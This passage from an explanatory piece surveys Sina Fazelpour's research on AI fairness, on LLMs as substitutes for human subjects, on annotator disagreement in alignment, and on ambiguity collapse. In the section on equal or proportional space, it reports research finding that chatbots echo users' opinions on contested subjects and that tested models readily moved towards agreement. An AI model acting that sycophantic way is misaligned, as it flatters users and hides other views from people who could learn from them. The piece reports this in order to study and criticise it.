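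The second reason concerns how people use the model. Suppose an opaque model is right about 90 patients in 100, and doctors accept all its predictions because they cannot check them. A simpler model is right about only 87, but doctors can see how it reaches its predictions, and they catch five of its 13 mistakes without overruling any correct predictions. Together, the doctors and the simpler model get 92 right. If the doctors wrongly overruled the simpler model more often than they corrected it, the opaque model would give better results, so a hospital would have to test the doctors and the model together.

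Time matters because the hospital's decisions now affect which patients it sees later and what data it has about them. If it gives more care to group B, those patients may visit more often, and the hospital's records of their needs will improve. A model that looks less accurate at first could then help produce a more accurate one.

Even so, some conflicts remain. Chouldechova's identity still holds, and a hospital with perfect records and too few beds would still have to choose whom to help. Fazelpour argues that a graph of accuracy against fairness does not by itself establish such a conflict. That seems right, and it is useful against a company that cites its own graph as proof that fairness reduces accuracy too much.

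### Can language models stand in for people?

A similar gap between a measurement and its target appears when researchers use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, in place of human subjects. LLMs are cheaper and faster than volunteers, and they sometimes answer as people do. In *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025), Yuan Gao, Dokyun Lee, Gordon Burtch and Fazelpour tested whether LLMs can stand in for people, using a game that the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012.

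Two players each ask for a whole-number amount of money from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 asks for 19 and gets 39 in total, and someone who expects 19 asks for 18. Each step down represents one more step of reasoning about the other player.

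If both players reasoned perfectly and cared only about their average winnings, they would choose at random in fixed proportions. Asking for 19 pays 19, plus another 20 if the other player asks for 20, so its average payoff equals a certain 20 only if the other player asks for 20 5 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 10 per cent for 19, 15 for 18, 20 for 17 and 25 for 16, which leaves 25 per cent for 15. Perfect players would therefore choose 17, 18 or 19 only 45 per cent of the time. In Arad and Rubinstein's original experiment, about three-quarters of the students did so.

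A good substitute for people has to reproduce this human pattern, including its departure from perfect play. Gao and colleagues found that nearly every method they tried failed to do so across many models, including GPT-4. The one method that succeeded required fine-tuning (further training) on a substantial amount of human data. The failures had varied and unpredictable causes, such as the language of the instructions and the role the researchers gave the model.

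Gao and colleagues first released the paper in 2024, so the models they tested are far weaker than current ones. But better reasoning would not necessarily solve the problem, because a model that played the game perfectly would be a poor substitute for students who did not.

Later work gives some support to both sides. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models in almost every experiment. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues replied in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) that Centaur's behaviour diverged systematically from people's when it had to generate choices itself. Researchers who want to replace volunteers need a model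 that can simulate a realistic participant from the start, which is harder than predicting a person's next choice from earlier ones.

Fazelpour has also proposed, with Terrence Neumann and Maria De-Arteaga, two checks for detecting when a language model is a poor substitute for people in *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025). Before collecting much human data, researchers can check whether the model's simulated opinions are logically consistent and whether they fit what people who know the subject would expect. None of the seven models tested on opinions relevant to fact-checking and content moderation passed every test, even with fine-tuning. Failing is a good reason not to rely on a model, though passing would not prove that it resembles people.

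### Imagination and uniform beliefs

In *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025), Fazelpour and Meica Magnani, a philosopher at Northeastern, considered how AI might affect what people can imagine becoming. People draw on stories, images and examples from their culture when they think about their future. An aspirational affordance is a possibility that these shared resources help someone imagine for herself. Suppose a girl in a fishing town asks a chatbot about careers and it suggests only jobs that people in her town already do. The chatbot may have made other futures harder for her to picture, even though it has not insulted her or refused her a job. Fazelpour and Magnani called this kind of damage aspirational harm.

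Families, schools and films can also narrow people's ambitions, but Fazelpour and Magnani gave three reasons to examine AI separately. Its influence may be stronger yet less public, because conversations with it are private, while many people can see the same film. AI also changes the other influences, because writers and teachers use it. And a few companies control the systems that reach a growing share of people. Fazelpour and Magnani identified a possible harm but did not measure how common it is. A chatbot could also tell the girl about careers that nobody in her town has heard of.

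Fazelpour has used simulations to study effects on whole communities. In *Authenticity and exclusion* (2025), he and Nil-Jana Akpinar modelled a social network on which people discuss both work and personal interests. Professional posts by members of a minority became less visible, and recommendation algorithms reduced their visibility further over time. Minority members who were more like the majority were seen more often. The algorithms can therefore pressure people to hide the differences that might make them useful to the group.

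*Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (2025), by Joseph O'Brien, Hannah Rubin, Kekoa Wong and Fazelpour, examines AI systems that adapt to each user and the danger of a community's beliefs becoming too uniform. A single AI system that gave everyone the same answer could spread a mistake as quickly as the fully trusting groups did in Fazelpour and Steel's simulation. Personalized answers might preserve some variety, but they could also give each user less reason to question what she already believes.

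## What does he say about aligning AI with human values?

Value alignment is the task of making AI systems act according to appropriate human values. Fazelpour discussed it in August 2023 on the On Wisdom podcast episode *Wise of the Machines (with Sina Fazelpour)*. According to the hosts' notes, he suggested that setting up AI to promote certain values may be a problem in a pluralistic society, where people disagree about what is harmful, fair or offensive. His later papers examine two points where that disagreement can be lost: when people judge the examples a model learns from, and when the model has to interpret a contested word.

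### How developers lose disagreement

Developers often align a language model by asking people to rate its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. The raters seldom all agree, so the developer has to combine their judgments. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argued that the usual methods lead to perspectival homogenization, the unjustified loss of relevant disagreement in designing, evaluating or aligning an AI system.

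Suppose five professional data annotators judge whether an online post is hateful. The post contains an innocent-looking word that some people use as a coded slur. Two annotators know this and call the post hateful. The other three see nothing wrong, so by majority vote the post enters the training data as harmless, with no sign that anyone objected. If only one annotator in five in the workforce knows the slur, randomly chosen panels of five will label about 6 per cent of such posts hateful. A model trained on those labels learns that the slur is acceptable.

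Majority voting can lose the two annotators' knowledge, and averaging the ratings weakens their influence. A company might also recruit nobody who knows the word, or publish its labels without reporting how the annotators voted. This worry is separate from the one about everybody using the same few AI models, because two platforms could each ignore their own dissenters and still make quite different mistakes if their majorities differed.

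Fazelpour and Fleisher wanted developers to look for the problem at every step instead of waiting to see whether the finished system misbehaves. One reason is that a late repair may miss the cause. For example, adding a fairness constraint to a model does not correct a badly chosen panel of annotators. Another is that different organizations often build different parts of a system. A firm that labels data can control how it treats disagreement, but not what a customer later does with the labels. Fazelpour and Fleisher also thought that exposing assumptions to scrutiny is valuable whatever the result.

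Fazelpour and his coauthors concluded that audits of AI development should examine how organizations handle disagreement. They criticized NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, to which Fazelpour had contributed, for overlooking this issue. A company could assemble the diverse team that the framework recommends and then outvote its dissenters. The paper does not discuss restricting or pausing AI development.

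### Why disagreement can improve knowledge

Fazelpour and Fleisher focused on how disagreement helps a group get things right, though there are also moral and political reasons to listen to dissenters. They drew on earlier research for four reasons why disagreement helps. The first, which also appears in Fazelpour's work with Steel, is that members of a diverse group may know different things and may share and question what they know more thoroughly.

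The second comes from standpoint theory, a tradition in feminist philosophy which holds that what people can know depends partly on their social situation. Members of a marginalized group who have thought together about their oppression and resisted it can develop concepts and habits of attention that other people lack. A Black woman with such a standpoint may recognize that "Strong Black Woman", which sounds like a compliment, can be a harmful stereotype.

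Open argument also helps, because people expect anyone who contradicts them to say why. Both sides then produce evidence they might otherwise have withheld and look hard for flaws in each other's case. Confirmation bias, which is harmful in a person thinking alone, can therefore be useful in a group. Finally, disagreement is evidence about how far to trust one's own judgment, which philosophers call higher-order evidence. A developer who learns that the annotators split three to two on a label should be less confident in it, even before finding out who is right.

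Whether a project gets these benefits depends on decisions at three stages. Before a task begins, its designers decide whether disagreement would help and whose views to seek. During the task, they decide who communicates with whom, and about what. Afterwards, they decide what to record and what to tell users. A bad decision at one stage can undo a good one at another. For example, carefully recording every vote doesn't help if nobody on the panel knew the slur.

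Fazelpour and Fleisher thought it was a mistake to take disagreement seriously only in matters of opinion and treat it as error everywhere else, as many researchers do. Medical experts disagree about how to label clinical data, even when there is a fact to discover. An evaluator may be the only one to notice that a harmless-looking answer would identify someone if an attacker combined it with another dataset. Similarly, testing a model for biological security risks takes technical knowledge, experience of attacking systems and an idea of what malicious users can do, and one tester may not have all of these.

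They also warned developers not to confuse a standpoint with a demographic label. People achieve a standpoint by working through an issue with others, so some members of a group will lack it and some outsiders can gain it. Adding three annotators from the group that the slur targets will not help if none of them has come across the word. This refines an earlier suggestion in Fazelpour and De-Arteaga's *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) that likely victims of hate speech may be better at identifying it. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga also noted that reading such posts all day may be especially hard on the people the posts attack.

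Fazelpour and Fleisher advise working with community leaders, civil society organizations and advocacy groups. This improves the chance of finding someone who knows the slur, but the developer then has to decide which organizations can speak for a community whose members disagree.

### Keeping votes or recording reasons

Annotators usually work alone, and the simplest remedy is to keep all their votes. In the example, the developer would record the post as 40 per cent hateful and train the model to reproduce that uncertainty. This is better than recording it as harmless. But another post might score 40 per cent because two annotators misread a joke. A platform that removes anything above 50 per cent would leave both posts up.

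Fazelpour and Fleisher wanted annotators to give reasons along with their labels and, where possible, exchange them. If two of five annotators wrote that a word in a post was a coded slur, the other three could look it up and change their minds. The developer could also check every other post that contained the word. If the two annotators had misread a joke, their explanation would show that too.

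Fazelpour and Fleisher based their argument for this framework on research in philosophy and the social sciences, and did not test it by experiment. Other researchers have tested parts of it. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected 27,375 ratings of AI responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, using five ways of combining the ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their measure, about 53 per cent more than majority voting (0.158). Using only unanimous ratings reduced it by 0.039, but raters had disagreed on 85 per cent of the responses, so this method presumably left the models much less to learn from.

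Averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all. This result is in tension with Fazelpour and Fleisher's claim that averaging is one of the methods that can weaken minority views. It does not refute the claim, because a model can become less toxic overall without learning what a particular minority knew.

A second test of keeping annotators' individual votes was less encouraging. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) concerns posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. Models trained on majority votes, on the full split of votes and on each annotator's separate judgments all did badly on these posts. The only improvement was that one model was suitably unsure about them. When two annotators chose different labels, they had highlighted much the same words 73.1 per cent of the time. Pointing out a missed word would settle the disagreement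 about the slur, but it would rarely have settled these disagreements, because the annotators had drawn the line in different places on the same evidence.

Asking people for their reasons can show how much of their disagreement is real. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators at first gave identical answers on 34 to 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked differing answers that could both be right, agreement rose to at least 72 per cent on every question.

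Some dataset makers already have annotators discuss their labels. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech research, lists 12 datasets whose makers held meetings only to resolve disagreements and 10 whose makers used meetings to refine their guidelines. Such meetings are evidently practical, but dissenting views can still be lost if a meeting ends in a single agreed label and nobody records what the dissenters said. Researchers could test Fazelpour and Fleisher's proposal directly by training one model on votes and another on exchanged reasons, then comparing the models' mistakes.

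### Cost, decisions and consensus

Collecting explanations takes longer than collecting votes, and arguments cause friction. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga had acknowledged that diverse groups may need more time to agree, or may polarize and never agree. Fazelpour and Fleisher replied that designers can reduce these problems by changing who communicates with whom and what they exchange. For example, annotators could read each other's written objections instead of all meeting. A developer with 10,000 posts might ask for reasons only where the votes were split. That would save a lot of money, but it would miss any post on which all five annotators had overlooked the slur.

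A platform must also decide whether to leave the post up. Fazelpour and Fleisher pointed to methods that keep annotators' separate judgments in the data and combine them only when someone needs a decision. The platform could then give more weight to annotators who know the relevant slang, and use a different rule for medical advice. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga added that people with different values can sometimes agree on what to do. One person may want the post removed to protect its targets, and another because it breaks the site's rules. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga offered no general solution for cases where people also disagree about what to do.

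Some researchers prefer to look for rules that people from opposing groups would all accept. Fazelpour and Fleisher objected that researchers using these methods usually look for agreement between participants' judgments without letting the participants argue, and so lose what the dissenters know. But when a company writes rules for millions of people, broad acceptance may be valuable in itself. Fazelpour and Fleisher's argument is only about knowledge, so it does not settle how much acceptance a developer should give up for a better-informed rule.

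*Position* (2026) also criticizes training a model on one combined set of preferences, but it makes a different objection to pluralism in alignment. Even coherent, locally legitimate preferences can harm society as a whole, and a fair procedure may endorse them. Fazelpour and Fleisher wanted to preserve only relevant disagreement, but they judged relevance mainly by whether the disagreement improves knowledge. A well-informed person can still want something harmful, so a developer would also need some moral limits.

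### Equal space or proportional space?

Disagreement can also disappear from a finished model's answers. Fazelpour and Fleisher cited research showing that chatbots tend to echo their users' opinions on contested subjects, which hides other views from people who might learn from them. Including those views raises the question of how much space to give each one.

Their answer uses two of the diversity concepts that Fazelpour had studied with Steel and then applied to AI with De-Arteaga. When competing views are equally justified, the egalitarian concept is appropriate and each view should get equal space. When there is a justified consensus, the representative concept is appropriate and space should be proportional to support. Engineers can measure balance with entropy:

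H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the answer that view *i* receives. With two views, H is 1 when each gets half the answer and about 0.19 when one gets 97 per cent. Suppose 97 of 100 specialists accept, on strong evidence, that a vaccine is safe. A chatbot designed to maximize entropy would give the three dissenters' view half the answer, about 17 times their share of the specialists, and users would think the question was open.

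This seems right for the vaccine, but someone has to decide that the consensus is justified, and the two sides often disagree about that. Counting how many people hold each view will not settle it, because the three dissenters might be the only specialists who had read a new trial, just as the two annotators were the only ones who knew the slur.

The purpose of the system matters too. If an image search for "surgeon" is supposed to mirror the world, its results should match the proportions of men and women in the profession. If gender is irrelevant to the query, an equal mix makes more sense. But search results also shape what people believe, and Fazelpour and De-Arteaga thought this could justify a normic approach, which here would give women more prominence.

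Later researchers have extended the idea to single conversations. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model should keep other reasonable views visible and change its answer in response to reasons, not pressure. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models, readily moved towards agreement but handled the disagreement poorly.

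In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) argued that work such as Fazelpour and Fleisher's still assumes majority and minority perspectives, and so misses narrowness that doesn't involve groups. They asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. The criticism is partly fair. Fazelpour and Fleisher did value variety in reasoning, but no group of dissenting annotators favours the other proofs, so handling dissenting votes better would not bring those proofs back.

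### When a model settles what a word means

Even if every annotator agreed that a model should avoid harmful answers, the model would still have to apply the word "harmful". In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) define ambiguity collapse as what happens when a language model settles on one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones, in a way that bypasses the discussion through which people normally work out such meanings. The definition covers words with several distinct senses, such as "harmful", which can refer to harm to bodies, feelings or reputations, and words with fuzzy edges, such as "tall". It excludes cases where the context makes one sense clearly correct.

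In 2023, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of having people review each book. The Bible is a borderline case under such a rule, but a yes or no from the chatbot hides both that fact and the reasons on each side.

People settle the meaning of ambiguous words all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave three reasons to worry more when language models do it. Models are so cheap and convenient that any pattern in their answers spreads widely. Users may treat a model's confident answer as final, though they would have argued with a friend. And a court or a medical board has named members and a procedure for appeals, while a chatbot usually has neither.

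The paper sorts the dangers into three levels. At the level of process, people lose the chance to think a question through, practise doing so, and help decide what contested words mean. A student who asks a chatbot about the green light in *The Great Gatsby* may get one settled meaning for a symbol she was supposed to puzzle over.

A model's output can itself mislead. A manager who asks for the most "qualified" applicant may get a name chosen for past productivity, when she cared more about who would work well with the team. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this normative smuggling, because the model's criterion replaces the manager's while appearing to be a neutral fact.

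The third level is shared language. If chatbots give different users different definitions of "equality", those users may argue without noticing that they mean different things. If all chatbots give the same definition, the alternatives may fade from use. Vagueness can also be useful. People with different complaints about debt, housing and wages could all march behind the slogan "we are the 99%", and a precise definition might have divided them. These are mostly arguments and examples so far, and the authors hoped others would measure how often the harms occur.

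### Written constitutions and the case for consistency

The problem is especially clear in constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. The principles must be general enough to apply everywhere, so they contain words such as "harmful" and "biased". Gur-Arieh and colleagues discussed an experiment by He and colleagues, who asked several models to apply Anthropic's principles to the same scenarios. In 85 per cent of the scenarios, the models disagreed about what would benefit humanity. The experimenters treated this as inconsistency and proposed tightening the rules or restricting how models interpret them.

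There is a good case for interpreting values consistently. If a model reads "harmful" differently at different times, it treats similar users differently, and nobody can predict or audit what it will do. Supporters of using language models in legal interpretation similarly argue that a consistent reading would leave judges less room to pick whichever dictionary suits them.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues answered that disagreement between models can reflect several reasonable moral positions, and that uniform answers might be worse because they would create a false impression of consensus. In their legal example, an American judge asked a chatbot whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". The question implies that there is one correct answer. A judge would ordinarily compare several definitions and publish reasons for choosing one, and lawyers could then challenge those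 reasons.

They are right that agreement between models does not prove that a reading is correct. Models may also disagree because some of them have made mistakes, so disagreement does not prove that every reading is reasonable. And if both agreement and disagreement can be symptoms of ambiguity collapse, neither is much use for detecting it. A better test is whether people can see which reading a model used, learn why, and challenge it. A company could pass that test with a single consistent reading if it published the reading and its reasons and gave people a way to object.

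Anthropic has since replaced its list of standalone principles with explanations of why its Claude models should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some high-stakes cases (*Claude's new constitution*, January 2026). Outsiders can dispute the published reasons, although the model still has to interpret them in each conversation.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accepted that a model must often choose one reading to be useful, and they objected only when the choice causes one of the harms they described. Their remedies include training models to ask what a user means or list the main possibilities, and giving users a simple control for switching between a best guess and the alternatives. They also described a content moderation system in which a model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the post goes to a human, who may also rewrite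 the policy. This would catch many borderline posts, but not the coded slur, because a model that had never learned the word would pass the post under every paraphrase.
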